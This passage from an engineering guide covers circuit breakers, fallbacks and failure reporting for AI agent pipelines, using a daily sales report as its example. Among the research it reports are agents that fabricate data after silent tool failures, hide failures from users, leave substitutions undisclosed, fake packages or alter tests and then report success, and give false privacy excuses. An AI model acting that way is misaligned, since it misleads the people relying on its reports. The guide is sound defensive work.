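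        return error UNAVAILABLE

    is_probe = (state is HALF_OPEN)
    if is_probe: probe_running = true
    result = validate(run_tool(request, time limit 30 s))
    if is_probe: probe_running = false

    if result is good and is_probe:
        successes = successes + 1
        if successes == 2:
            state = CLOSED
            failures = []
    if result counts as a failure:
        add now to failures, drop entries older than 60 s
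        if is_probe or (state is CLOSED and length(failures) >= 10):
            state = OPEN
            probe_time = now + 30 s
    return result
```

The retry loop should call this function instead of the tool and stop as soon as it gets `UNAVAILABLE`. Wrapping the breaker around the whole retry loop would count three failed attempts as one failure, so a threshold of ten would take 30 calls to reach.

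### Choosing the settings

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives example circuit breaker values for agents. PraisonAI, an agent framework, puts a breaker around every tool call by default.

| Setting | AWS example | PraisonAI default |
|---|---|---|
| Window for counting failures | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Threshold for opening | 50% errors, or 5 timeouts in a row | 5 failures |
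| Cooling-off time | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Successful probes needed to close | not given | 2 |

A fixed failure count suits a tool with moderate, steady traffic. At 10,000 calls a minute, ten failures are an error rate of only 0.1%, so a busy tool needs a percentage threshold instead. A percentage threshold also needs a minimum number of calls. If a healthy tool fails on 5% of calls, a window of two calls will reach a 50% error rate 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²), while a window of 20 calls will almost never reach it.

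A short cooling-off time lets more calls through to a failing tool, while a long one keeps blocking a tool after it has recovered. Microsoft suggests starting with a few seconds and increasing it to a few minutes if the fault persists.

One successful probe is weak evidence that a tool has recovered when the fault is intermittent. If half of all calls fail at random, a single probe succeeds 50% of the time, and two in a row succeed 25%. Probes should also be calls that only read data. If a real email request were used as a probe and timed out, nobody would know whether the email had been sent.

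### What a shared breaker saves

Suppose the company now has 200 shops and runs a separate sales report for each. The database stops responding, and every run makes three attempts with a 30-second time limit:

200 runs × 3 attempts × 30 seconds = 18,000 seconds = 5 hours

This is the total waiting time across all runs, without the pauses between attempts. The database also receives 600 calls that it can't answer.

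A shared breaker opens after ten failures. It then cools off for 30 seconds before each probe, and each probe takes 30 seconds to time out, so the breaker sends one probe a minute. In a ten-minute outage, the database receives about 20 calls (ten failures and ten probes), which spend a total of ten minutes waiting. All other calls get an immediate error.

This estimate assumes that the first failures arrive before many more calls go out. If all 200 runs start in the same second, they all send their first call before any times out. The breaker then prevents only the 400 retries, and the database receives about 210 calls. The harness can get closer to 20 by allowing at most ten database calls at once. Engineers call such a limit a bulkhead. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) lists both bulkheads and circuit breakers among the features of its framework for agents built on small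 models.

An open circuit also blocks calls that would have worked. If the database recovers just after a failed probe, the breaker still rejects calls for another 30 seconds. The sales reports can wait that long, so the harness can save the rejected requests and retry them once the circuit closes, as Microsoft suggests.

### What should count as a failure

A breaker that checks only status codes never opens when the database returns an empty list with status 200. In the pseudocode above, the validator runs inside the breaker, so a result with only 80 of 120 orders counts as a failure, just as a timeout does. The validator also checks probe results, because otherwise an empty list with status 200 could close the circuit while the database was still broken.

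Not every error should count, however:

| Result | Effect on the breaker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, dropped connection, server error | Count it | Other calls will probably fail too |
| Missing rows or fields, outdated data | Count it | The tool is returning unusable data |
| "Too many requests" with a waiting time | Open at once for that time | More calls would only get the same answer |
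| Invalid request | Ignore it | The mistake is the agent's |
| Unusual but possible value | Ignore it | The value may be correct |
| Confirmed empty result | Ignore it | The tool worked |

If the circuit breaker counted invalid requests as failures, one agent that kept sending them could block the tool for all the others. If it counted unusual values, it could also block the tool on a record sales day, when a plausibility check might flag correct totals from many shops at once.

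Permission errors are harder to classify. PraisonAI ignores them because they don't show that a tool is broken. That makes sense when each user has a separate account. But if all 200 reports use one account and its password expires, every call will fail until someone renews the password. In that case, the breaker should open after the first permission error and alert an engineer.

### One breaker for each run, or one for all

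A circuit breaker that covers only one run rarely gets enough calls to trip. With three attempts per run, it can't reach a threshold of five or ten. Agents that decide for themselves whether to retry rarely reach it either. When Kaynar and colleagues gave agents persistent faults, fewer than one run in ten had three or more retries of the same visibly failing call. A per-run breaker can still stop an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't help the next run.

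A shared breaker has to store its state outside the memory of any one program so that runs on other machines can see it. The design in AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* uses a database table that includes the time when an open circuit expires. The harness has to update this record atomically, or two runs could start a probe at the same time. If the table is unavailable, the harness can reasonably let calls through, because the validator still checks every result.

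A breaker should cover whatever fails together, which may be several tools or only part of what one tool reaches. If `get_orders` and `count_orders` read from the same database, they can share a breaker. A tool that fetches web pages needs a separate breaker for each website, or one dead site would block all the others. Microsoft gives a similar warning about databases split into parts, since one part can fail while the rest still work.

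An operator should also be able to open the circuit by hand. For example, an engineer might learn that 40 of yesterday's orders never reached the database, a failure the automatic checks can't detect. Forcing the circuit open gives every agent an explicit error until someone restores the missing orders.

Developers should check that every call passes through the breaker. In PraisonAI, asynchronous calls (which let the program do other work while it waits) used to bypass the breaker.

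### Tools that agents rarely call

The original sales report queries the database once a morning. With three attempts a day, a 60-second window never contains ten failures, so the breaker never opens. AWS recommends a breaker for every external dependency, but Microsoft warns that it may add complexity where ordinary retries are enough. Microsoft's advice is more convincing for a single daily report.

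If other programs use the same database, the report can share their breaker, which already counts their failures. Otherwise, the harness can run a health check, a small test call that shows whether the tool works. PraisonAI runs one every 30 seconds by default.

A health check that looks only at the status misses the same failures as a breaker that does so. A better check requests something with a known answer, such as the number of orders on a day last month. If the database previously returned 120 for that day and now returns 80 or nothing, the harness can open the circuit before the report starts. This check can't show whether yesterday's orders are complete, so the harness still has to validate the actual result.

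### What the agent sees when the circuit is open

An open breaker still has to return a message, and the wording matters when a language model will read it. PraisonAI returns a record whose error text names the tool and gives the reason as "too many recent failures". The record also includes a field marking the circuit as open, along with the advice "Wait for recovery_timeout (60s) or investigate recent tool failures."

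This is clear to an engineer but less suitable for an agent. Many agents have no way to wait, so they may call the tool again. The suggestion to investigate could also encourage a capable agent to look for another way into the database. By default, PraisonAI returns the record as a normal result instead of raising an exception, so a harness that treats only exceptions as errors could label it a success.

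For the sales report, the breaker could return this message in the MCP error format:

```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "UNAVAILABLE: The harness did not call get_orders,
      because the order database has failed repeatedly since
      06:02. You have no order data for yesterday. Do not call
      get_orders again in this run. Report that the sales total
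      is unavailable and give this reason."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The message states the true reason in words the agent can pass on to the manager. "The circuit breaker is open" would mean little to most readers, and a bare "unavailable" could prompt guesses about permissions or policy. If the pipeline has an approved fallback, the message should name it.

The statement that the harness did not make the call is especially useful for writes. If the breaker rejects a call to send an email, for example, that attempt certainly didn't send it, whereas a call that times out might have. The harness can therefore record the write as failed instead of unknown, provided that no earlier attempt in the same run timed out.

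Microsoft also allows an open breaker to return a default value instead of an error. For the sales report, a default of zero would be another unsignalled failure.

### Removing the tool or returning an error

The harness could instead remove `get_orders` from the agent's list of tools while the circuit is open. This prevents useless calls and lets the agent plan without the tool from the start. However, an agent may also invent a tool it doesn't have.

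In *The Reasoning Trap* (October 2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues tested whether models hallucinate when the tool they need is missing. They took 296 tools from an existing benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write a question for each that no model could answer without the tool, such as the current time in a particular village. They then gave the tested model either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judge model marked an answer as a hallucination if the tested model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

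| Model | No tools | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The second condition resembles the situation of a sales agent that has lost `get_orders` but can still send email. Yin and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about tool use, which hallucinated in 90.2% of cases without tools and in every case with an irrelevant one. Telling the model not to use tools missing from the prompt lowered these rates only to 87.5% and 98.9%. Further training on examples of honest and dishonest answers lowered them to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

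These results suggest caution about removing tools from small models, but they don't show that returning an error is better, because Yin and colleagues didn't test a tool that stayed in the list and failed. They also used different prompts in the two conditions, and only the prompt for the condition with the irrelevant tool included an instruction to keep calling functions until the model had an answer. Calling a calculator for a weather question is a mistake, but it doesn't by itself give the user false data. The models are also small and more than a year old.

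*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that includes both situations. It tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change. In 34 pairs, the changed version lacked a tool the task required. In another 34, the tool stayed in the list but returned an error on every call. No other tool could replace it in either case, so the agent had to say it could not do the task.

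The table shows how often the models did this correctly, counting only tasks they had handled correctly with working tools. The group averages are calculated from each model's published results.

| Models | Tool removed | Tool visible but failing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (7) | 71% | 94% |
| Anthropic (3) | 97% | 80% |
| Google (2) | 76% | 64% |
| Others (5) | 77% | 52% |
| All 17 | 78% | 76% |

(A summary in the paper gives lower averages and labels them as abstention. Those figures match the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right.)

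The overall rates are almost equal, but the models differ greatly. All seven OpenAI models did better when the tool stayed visible, and all three Anthropic models did better when it was absent. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined correctly in 100% of cases without the tool and in 60% when the tool returned errors. Each model attempted each task only once, and the two conditions used different tasks, so some of these gaps may come from the tasks or from chance.

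The test also does not measure invented data directly, because it fails both agents that stop without an explanation and agents that make up an answer. In at least one failure after a tool was removed, the agent did invent data. Gemini 3 Flash lost a tool for checking disaster-relief supplies and hallucinated the result without calling any tool. In the three task categories where the problem appeared only in a tool's output, 74% of failures came from agents that had already received that output and carried on.

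Keeping the tool in the list and returning a declared error is still sensible for most pipelines. An agent without `get_orders` can truthfully say it has no tool for order data, but then nobody learns that the database is down. If the harness removes the tool, it should put the reason in the prompt.

After a tool is removed partway through a run, the agent may still copy earlier calls to it from the prompt. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that filtering the visible tools can't stop a call to a tool outside the list, so the harness has to check the name in every call and return an error if the tool is unavailable. The harness should also reject an answer that follows a call it never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, most of the fabricated tool use arose because the harness accepted a tool call and a final answer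 in the same response.

Since the results vary so much between models, a developer should try both options with the pipeline's own model. If a step can do nothing without the tool, it is simpler for the harness to check the breaker before starting the agent and, if the circuit is open, send a fixed message such as "No total today: the order database is unavailable" instead of running the agent.

### Does a breaker reduce invented data?

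In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, agents almost never misled anyone after a declared error. A circuit breaker should therefore help whenever it replaces a misleading result with an error, but this is an inference, because the experiment did not include a breaker.

The sources that recommend breakers don't show whether they reduce invented answers. AWS calls breakers the "single most effective control" against cascading failures, but gives no data and doesn't mention invented answers. Srivastava and colleagues compared their whole framework with others on task success, speed and memory, so their results don't isolate the effect of the breakers. Bholani proposes rerouting calls while a tool's circuit is open, but states that the breaker part is an untested design.

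If a validator already turns bad results into errors, a breaker adds protection only against the bad results that the validator misses. Suppose agents make 100 calls to a failing database. Fifty return a visible error, 10 return incomplete data that passes the validator, and 40 return correct data. If the agents do simple lookups and are dishonest as often as in Sethi's experiment (18.8% after an unsignalled failure, never after a declared error), the 10 incomplete results lead to about two dishonest answers. A breaker that blocked all 100 calls would prevent those two answers, but it would also block the 40 correct results.

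On longer tasks, the same breaker could do harm. With the fabrication rates from Kaynar's payload experiment (35.2% for partial data and 16.0% for an explicit denial), the expected numbers of fabrications are:

without a breaker: 10 × 35.2% + 50 × 16.0% = 11.5

with a breaker: 100 × 16.0% = 16

The first figure leaves out ordinary mistakes in the 40 runs with correct data. If agents would get more than about 11% of those runs wrong without the breaker, it is still a net benefit. Otherwise, it causes more fabrications than it prevents, because it turns good results into errors and some agents respond to errors by making something up.

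This is only an illustration, and a breaker would rarely block every call, but the example suggests that a breaker works best when the agent has little room to improvise. In the sales report, the step that fetches the orders can stop as soon as the circuit opens. An agent that searches many sources for an answer needs protection beyond the breaker's error message.

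## Choosing a fallback that does not hide the failure

When the retries run out or the circuit opens, the pipeline can stop or use a fallback, which is a substitute for the failed source. A fallback can let the morning's sales report go out, but it can also hide the failure again. Each substitute value therefore needs a label that stays with it all the way to the reader.

### Fallbacks and their labels

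The table first lists the fallbacks that supply a value, roughly from least to most misleading. Asking a person and stopping come last because they delay the report, not because they are riskier.

| Fallback | What it preserves | How it can become invented data | Label it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent tool | The full answer | The second source is behind, or measures something slightly different | Source, quantity measured, and time up to which the data is complete |
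| Cached value | A figure that was once correct | The agent presents last week's total as yesterday's | The date the data describes |
| Partial answer | The data that arrived | The agent presents the total of 80 orders as the total of all 120 | Rows received and rows expected |
| Weaker model | A finished report from the same data | The model overlooks a fault or makes up a figure | Name of the model, and a flag for extra checks |
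| Default value | A filled-in field | A reader takes a zero for a real zero | "No data" and the reason, in place of a number |
| Person | Judgement, and access to other sources | The person guesses or relies on memory | Who supplied the figure, and from where |
| Stop | Trust in the reports that do arrive | A later step fills the gap | The true reason |

A substitute tool is only safe if it returns the same information as the tool it replaces. Suppose the order database is down and the harness reads the payment system instead, which recorded $52,900 yesterday. Some customers pay by invoice weeks later, so this isn't the order total. If the agent reported that yesterday's sales came to $52,900, it would be wrong even though the payment system worked correctly.

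An agent that looks for its own substitutes can end up answering a different question. In one run by Li and colleagues, a search filtered on "engineering" found nothing, so the model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 rows. It then tried another search term, but if it had stopped at that result, it would have had a well-formed count of the wrong thing. It is safer for the developer to approve substitutes in advance.

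A cache can contain an error message instead of data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system in daily use. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page in a cache. A language model read the error text and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as a routine digest. The harness should validate a value before caching it and set a maximum age that suits the data. A week is too long for a share price but usually fine for a product description.

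An agent that receives a partial answer may fill the gap by extrapolating. The 80 orders that arrived average $448.75, which gives $53,850 for 120 orders. That is close to the true $54,300, but only because the missing orders are of similar size. If they had come from one wholesale customer, the figure could be far off. The report can include an extrapolated figure only if it is labelled as an estimate.

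A pipeline may switch to a weaker model when the main model's provider is down. The weaker model gets the same data but may invent more, because fabrication rates differ widely between models. Step 2 of the sales report only adds up amounts, so a line of code is a better fallback there than a weaker model.

Agents can also fall back on what the model learned in training, even if no developer sets this up. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent never made a successful call to its tool for exploring API documentation. It still wrote a detailed comparison of the well-known services GitHub and GitLab, and scored 4.4 out of 10 for the task. Answering from training can be useful for general knowledge like this if the answer is labelled as such, but it can't supply current data such as yesterday's orders.

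A default value causes the most trouble when it looks like a measurement. If a shop sells $54,300 a day and the harness records zero for one day without data, the weekly average falls to about $46,500. A default is fine for a setting such as the date format, where a wrong choice does little harm.

A bad fallback can be worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents whose tools kept returning misleading output could do worse than agents that received no evidence about the task. It also found that telling agents to be sceptical helped only a little.

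### Finding a substitute route automatically

AWS recommends that critical tools fall back in a fixed order, first to a second tool, then to a reduced service, and then to a person. This order belongs in a shared list of tools, so developers can update it in one place. A fixed order gets harder to maintain when several tools fail together, because eight tools that can each be up or down have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

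Bholani avoids listing these combinations by treating recovery as a search for the cheapest route. The developer draws the tools as a graph, in which connections show which tool can follow which, and each has a cost. The router then works as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path, picks a route from the request to the goal.
2. If a tool fails, the router sets the cost of its connections to infinity.
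3. It searches again from the current step and keeps the work already done.
4. If no route is left, it asks a language model to choose a more modest goal or escalate the problem.

For the sales report, the graph might contain three routes to yesterday's total:

| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| Order database | 1 |
| Backup file → select yesterday's orders | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Payment system → unpaid invoices → merge the two | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

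If the database and the backup file both fail, the search finds the three-step route without a special rule for that combination.

Bholani compared the router with the hand-written workflow and an agent whose model reasoned about every step, using the same 19 scenarios in customer support, travel booking and content moderation.

| Method | Correct | Model calls | Tool calls | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
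| Graph router | 19 | 9 | 66 | 0 |
| Model decides every step | 19 | 123 | 93 | 0 |
| Hand-written workflow | 16 | 0 | 87 | 3 |

The router needed 93% fewer model calls than the reasoning agent but was no more accurate. The tools and the language model were simulated, and the only failures tested were outages, not wrong data. The results therefore show that the search finds the planned routes, but not that the answers would be right in a real system. The developer also has to draw the graph by hand.

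Such a search would probably help most with substitutes that take several steps, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled much worse than direct replacements in ToolMaze. However, the router compares only the weights of the routes and doesn't check whether their results mean the same thing. If the payment system is the lowest-weight route left, the router will take it, even if the result excludes unpaid invoices. The developer should label each route when drawing the graph.

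### Whether the agent should know

Bholani's router switches tools without involving the model and logs each switch. This is fast and cheap, and it leaves no gap for the model to fill with an invented value. But a model can't report a substitution it doesn't know about, so Dip and colleagues designed SilentGuard never to repair a value itself. Instead, it reports to the agent which value failed and which other tool could redo the step.

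Silently replacing a failed data source is harmless only while the substitute gives the same answer as the original, and somebody has to check that it does. In the sales report example, suppose the order database fails and the harness silently reads a backup with all 120 orders. The email gives the correct total of $54,300, and a log entry for the engineers is enough. If the harness silently reads the payment system instead, the agent writes that sales came to $52,900. The log records the true source, but the manager doesn't read it.

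Such checks can fail. Dip and colleagues also tested an automatic repair, in which the harness recounted the records by another route and passed on the new count. It worked well on the faults it was designed for, with 57.3% correct answers, compared with 2.4% when the harness withheld the value. It was much less reliable on the six fault types that the team wrote later (216 tasks, without an agent):

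| Harness | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withholds the value | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repairs the value | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Of the 102 wrong counts, 49 were repairs that the harness had marked as verified. With one fault, the repair raised the number of wrong counts from 20 to 34 out of 36. A reader could not have told these figures from correct ones.

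An agent that is told about a problem may not tell the reader. When Dip and colleagues attached warnings to suspect counts, only 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shopping agent that noted an important restriction in its private reasoning but left it out of its reply to the customer.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a stored memory that conflicted with their instructions for a task. In 98.8% of the 887 runs where the agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no text. This is partly because a tool call has little room for an explanation. But in 70% of the 506 runs that included text, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor the source it had overruled.

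The choice of a substitute and the duty to disclose it can be separate. The harness can pick the substitute from an approved list, give the agent the label, and also print the label in the final output itself. For the payment system, step 1 could return this record:

```
{
  "value": 52900.00,
  "measures": "payments received, not orders placed",
  "source": "payment system",
  "data_for": "2026-12-04",
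  "replaces": "get_orders",
  "reason": "order database unavailable since 06:02"
}
```

A fixed template can turn the record into the opening lines of the email: "Payments received on 4 December: $52,900. The order total is missing because the order database was unavailable." The agent can add a comment below, but it can't remove the label. None of these experiments compared the same substitution with and without a label, so nobody knows how much invented data labelling would prevent.

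### The case against fallbacks

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company's engineers almost never use fallbacks. Fallback code rarely runs, so its bugs stay hidden for months or years. Tests seldom reproduce the conditions of a real outage, when many machines fail together. Fallbacks also often add load to a system that is already in trouble.

The article's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website showed shipping speeds, which each web server read from a local cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, along with Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

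The same could happen to a company with 200 shops. If the order database fails and all 200 reports fall back to the payment system at once, customers may be unable to pay. A fallback therefore needs its own limit on simultaneous calls.

A hidden fallback can also last much longer than the people running the system realise. In another of Wu's cases, a component couldn't find a configuration file and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days. It recorded the switch in a log that nobody read. The tests all passed because they used the same wrong location for the file.

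Amazon recommends using the second route all the time. A service that regularly runs both routes and treats both as valid sources will reveal a broken route before an outage. For the sales report, step 1 could read both the database and the backup file every morning, which adds one read a day, and alert an engineer if the counts differ.

By contrast, AWS's advice for agents lists the lack of a fallback as a mistake, because the agent then has to return an error or halt. Amazon's objection to fallbacks is based on experience and one old outage, not on measurements, but it is convincing for any fallback that runs only in an emergency. For a sales report, returning an error isn't a mistake if the alternative is an untested source. Amazon also suggests letting the caller handle the error, which needs more care when the caller is a language model.

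### Silent fallbacks in generated code

Coding agents now write much of the software around other agents, and they may add fallbacks that nobody asked for. A generated tool for the sales report could look like this:

```
def get_orders(day):
    try:
        return {"status": "ok", "rows": query_database(day)}
    except Exception:
        return {"status": "ok", "rows": []}
```

If the database is down, the last line reports a success with no orders. The code hides the error before the harness can react to it. Removing the `try` and `except` would let the error through.

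Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, automatically scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 similar files attributed to people for such patterns. The scanner found 263 cases of suppressed errors in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Scattered fallbacks were about equally common, with 33 cases in the AI files and 35 in the human ones. These results support the claim that AI-written code hides errors more often, but not that it contains more fallbacks. Parris both proposed the hypothesis and built the scanner, and some of the patterns it flags are deliberate and harmless.

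A second model may miss these problems in review. In a small comparison on three files, the scanner reported 22 failed checks, and a language model marked 17 of them as passed. The scanner isn't always right, but its rules don't depend on a model's judgement.

Models also write code that produces fake results when a problem is too hard. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, asked three low-cost models to solve 992 mathematical problems in Java. The models had to submit their first draft and were not allowed to insert known answers. Of the 7,593 solutions, 38.4% did not really try to compute the answer, and only about one in nine of those disclosed this in a comment. In one setup, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a function that scrambled the problem's number into a plausible-looking answer, and used it for 792 problems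 without getting any right. Many of the problems were very hard and the models couldn't test their code, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes the closest match to a failed tool. Agents had to set up a program and run its tests, but they had no legitimate way to obtain a package the program needed. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests. A setup agent called SetupX did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. It reported most of these runs as successes. One agent cited the rule, then wrote the fake package anyway and described it as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

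Matter got much better results with a simpler agent that had a direct rule, a tool for reporting the problem, and an automatic stop after the report. Each of the two models tested faked the package in all 16 runs without these measures and in none of 16 with them. The samples are small and cover only two missing packages.

Fake data is normal in software tests, where a mock stands in for a real database. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) and found that coding agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests. This finding doesn't show that mock data ends up in finished programs, but a test that uses only a mock will pass even if the real order database returns nothing. At least one test should therefore call the real tool.

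### Matching the fallback to the decision

The right fallback depends on what the pipeline will do with the value. An input is required if the action could be wrong without it. An action is reversible if somebody can easily undo it before it does harm. Emailing a sales report can count as reversible, even though nobody can unsend the email, because a clearly labelled figure does little damage and is easy to correct. Paying a bonus based on the same figure can't count as reversible.

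A pipeline should also collect and check every required input before it takes an irreversible step. In the AgentAbstain test, Liu and colleagues saw leading models cancel a customer's flight before discovering that no suitable replacement existed. The models then reported the problem honestly, but too late to help the customer.

The developer should make these choices in advance so the agent doesn't have to make them during an outage. The rules below are a cautious starting point, but no experiment has tested them.

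| Input | Action | Example | Permitted fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Reversible | Email yesterday's sales total | An equivalent source, or a labelled cached or partial figure. Otherwise, report that the total is unavailable. No default values. |
| Required | Irreversible | Pay staff a bonus based on the total | An equivalent source that has passed the same checks as the original. Otherwise, ask a person or stop. |
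| Optional | Reversible | Add last year's figure for comparison | Any labelled substitute, or leave the figure out and mention that it is missing. |
| Optional | Irreversible | Add a personal note to a bonus payment | Leave the note out and make the payment, provided that every required input is confirmed. |

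## Giving the agent a way to say it has no answer

When no permitted fallback is left, the agent should report that the data is unavailable, but its instructions may not include that option. Sethi and colleagues read the system prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for handling a tool error or an unusable result. Adding such an instruction can often keep the agent from inventing data, as long as it can tell from the payload that something is wrong.

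### What the framework prompts leave out

The team ran its benchmark with the prompts of three open-source frameworks. The rate of dishonest answers was 24.7% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents's, compared to 14.1% with the team's own deployment prompt.

The researchers note that CrewAI's prompt also has the firmest wording about giving a final answer. That wording is a plausible cause, but three prompts are too few to establish it. The ranking is also uncertain because the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a different procedure, in which the model answered from a replayed tool result instead of calling the tool.

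A firmer instruction to rely on the tool's output did not raise the rate, which was 12.1% with the firmer wording and 14.1% with the original.

### A required status line

The team's remedy is an instruction to write one line before every answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The agent must choose `FAILED` whenever the tool gave it no usable value. The instruction lists examples, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. For the sales report, an answer might then look like this:

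```
retrieval_status: FAILED
The order database returned no rows, so I cannot give yesterday's total.
```

The researchers compared this with two instructions that told the model to verify the payload but named no failure state. All the tests used the same 688 questions.

| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest answers | Rate | Answers that became honest | Answers that became dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
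| None | 97 | 14.10% | – | – |
| Status line added | 6 | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
| "Rely on the tool" replaced by "verify" | 31 | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| "Verify" added | 45 | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. The results fit that explanation, but the benefit could also come from the examples in the instruction, which cover all of the benchmark's eight failure types except outdated and truncated results. Or it could come from having the model write down a judgement before it answers, which may help in the same way as written reasoning. A developer who shortens the instruction could therefore lose part of the benefit.

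The status line also helped with the framework prompts, though less:

| Prompt | Without the line | With the line | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's deployment prompt | 14.1% | 0.9% | 94% |
| CrewAI (half of the domains) | 28.3% | 6.1% | 78% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% | 73% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% | 52% |

All of these results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction to verify also reduced fabrication in three other models, but the team did not test the status line on them.

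### How far to trust the flag

The harness can find the status line with a simple text search. When the agent wrote `FAILED`, the answer below it was honest in 99.7% to 99.9% of cases, but the agent fabricated 46% to 49% of the time when it left the line out. The harness should therefore treat a missing line as a failure.

An agent can correctly flag a failure and still give a false reason for it, as some answers that began with `FAILED` did. In the sales report, the harness can avoid this by taking the reason from the tool's error message instead of the agent's text.

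The larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not measure how often the line makes an agent reject a valid result. Every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so `FAILED` was always the right flag, and an agent that wrote it every time would have looked perfect.

This could matter a lot because most tool calls succeed. Suppose an agent does 1,000 lookups and 10 fail silently. At the benchmark's rate of 18.8%, about two of those failures would lead to dishonest answers, and the status line would prevent most of them. If it also made the agent reject 2% of the 990 good results, the pipeline would lose about 20 correct answers. That may still be worthwhile for a payment system, but a developer should measure the rejection rate first, for example by replaying 100 past days with complete orders and counting the `FAILED` lines.

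### Why a plea for honesty does less

For their longer tasks, Kaynar and colleagues tried a simpler instruction, telling agents to report when data was unavailable and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. The table shows how often agents fabricated data.

| Fault | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
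| Partial data | 38% | 40% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |

The instruction barely reduced the share of correct answers, from 45.6% to 44.9%, so agents evidently did not start giving up on tasks they could still solve. But it did not help with partial data, the fault that misled them most.

These results look much weaker than those for the status line, although this instruction also gave the agent an alternative to answering. The payloads probably explain much of the difference. In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, the requested value was usually visibly missing or unreadable. An agent asked for a bank balance can see that "#Zx!!" is not one, and the status line makes it check. In the partial-data tests, agents received plausible rows with nothing to show that others were missing, so they had no sign of a failure to report.

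The tasks also differed, and a wrong total on a longer task can come from an ordinary mistake, which no honesty instruction will prevent. Nobody has tested the status line on plausible partial data, but an agent that receives 80 well-formed orders would probably write `OK` and add them up.

Putting the expected count of 120 orders in the prompt would give the agent a reason to write `FAILED`, but a completeness check in code is more reliable. Such instructions may help some models far more than others, as ToolMaze's warning about failing tools did.

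### Output formats that leave no room for a failure

Agents do not always report a tool failure honestly, even when they get a clear error message. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* tested eleven models on questions about a file that their tools could not open. The tools returned error messages, but the share of answers that hid the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Agents that openly said they were guessing counted as honest.

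The agents ran on smolagents, whose prompt includes the line "Don't give up!", but the tasks are a more likely cause of the result. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after declared errors with the smolagents prompt, so that line alone can't explain it. Some of the tasks required a fixed format such as multiple choice, in which an agent can always pick an option, while a lookup of a fictional bank balance gives an agent nothing to guess from. The researchers found that agents hid failures more often when tasks had several parts or strict output formats. Adding an instruction against this had only a limited effect.

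A format that requires a number puts the sales agent in a similar position. If step 1 must return `{"total": <number>}`, the agent cannot report a failure without breaking the format. The developer can instead allow an empty value and require a status:

```
{
  "retrieval_status": "FAILED",
  "total": null,
  "reason": "get_orders returned no rows"
}
```

The harness should reject any record that combines `FAILED` with a number, or `OK` with a null. This follows from the findings on strict formats, but no experiment has compared the two versions.

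### Privacy wording and false excuses

General safety language can make the agent's explanation less truthful. Singh repeated the experiment on silent failures with a short extra instruction in the system prompt to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorized information.

Unfaithful refusals rose from 1 in 396 answers (0.25%) to 15 in 380 (3.95%). In one, the agent blamed "privacy and security protocols" for a missing allergy history, when the tool had returned no usable data. A person who labelled the refusals without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 15 of the 16.

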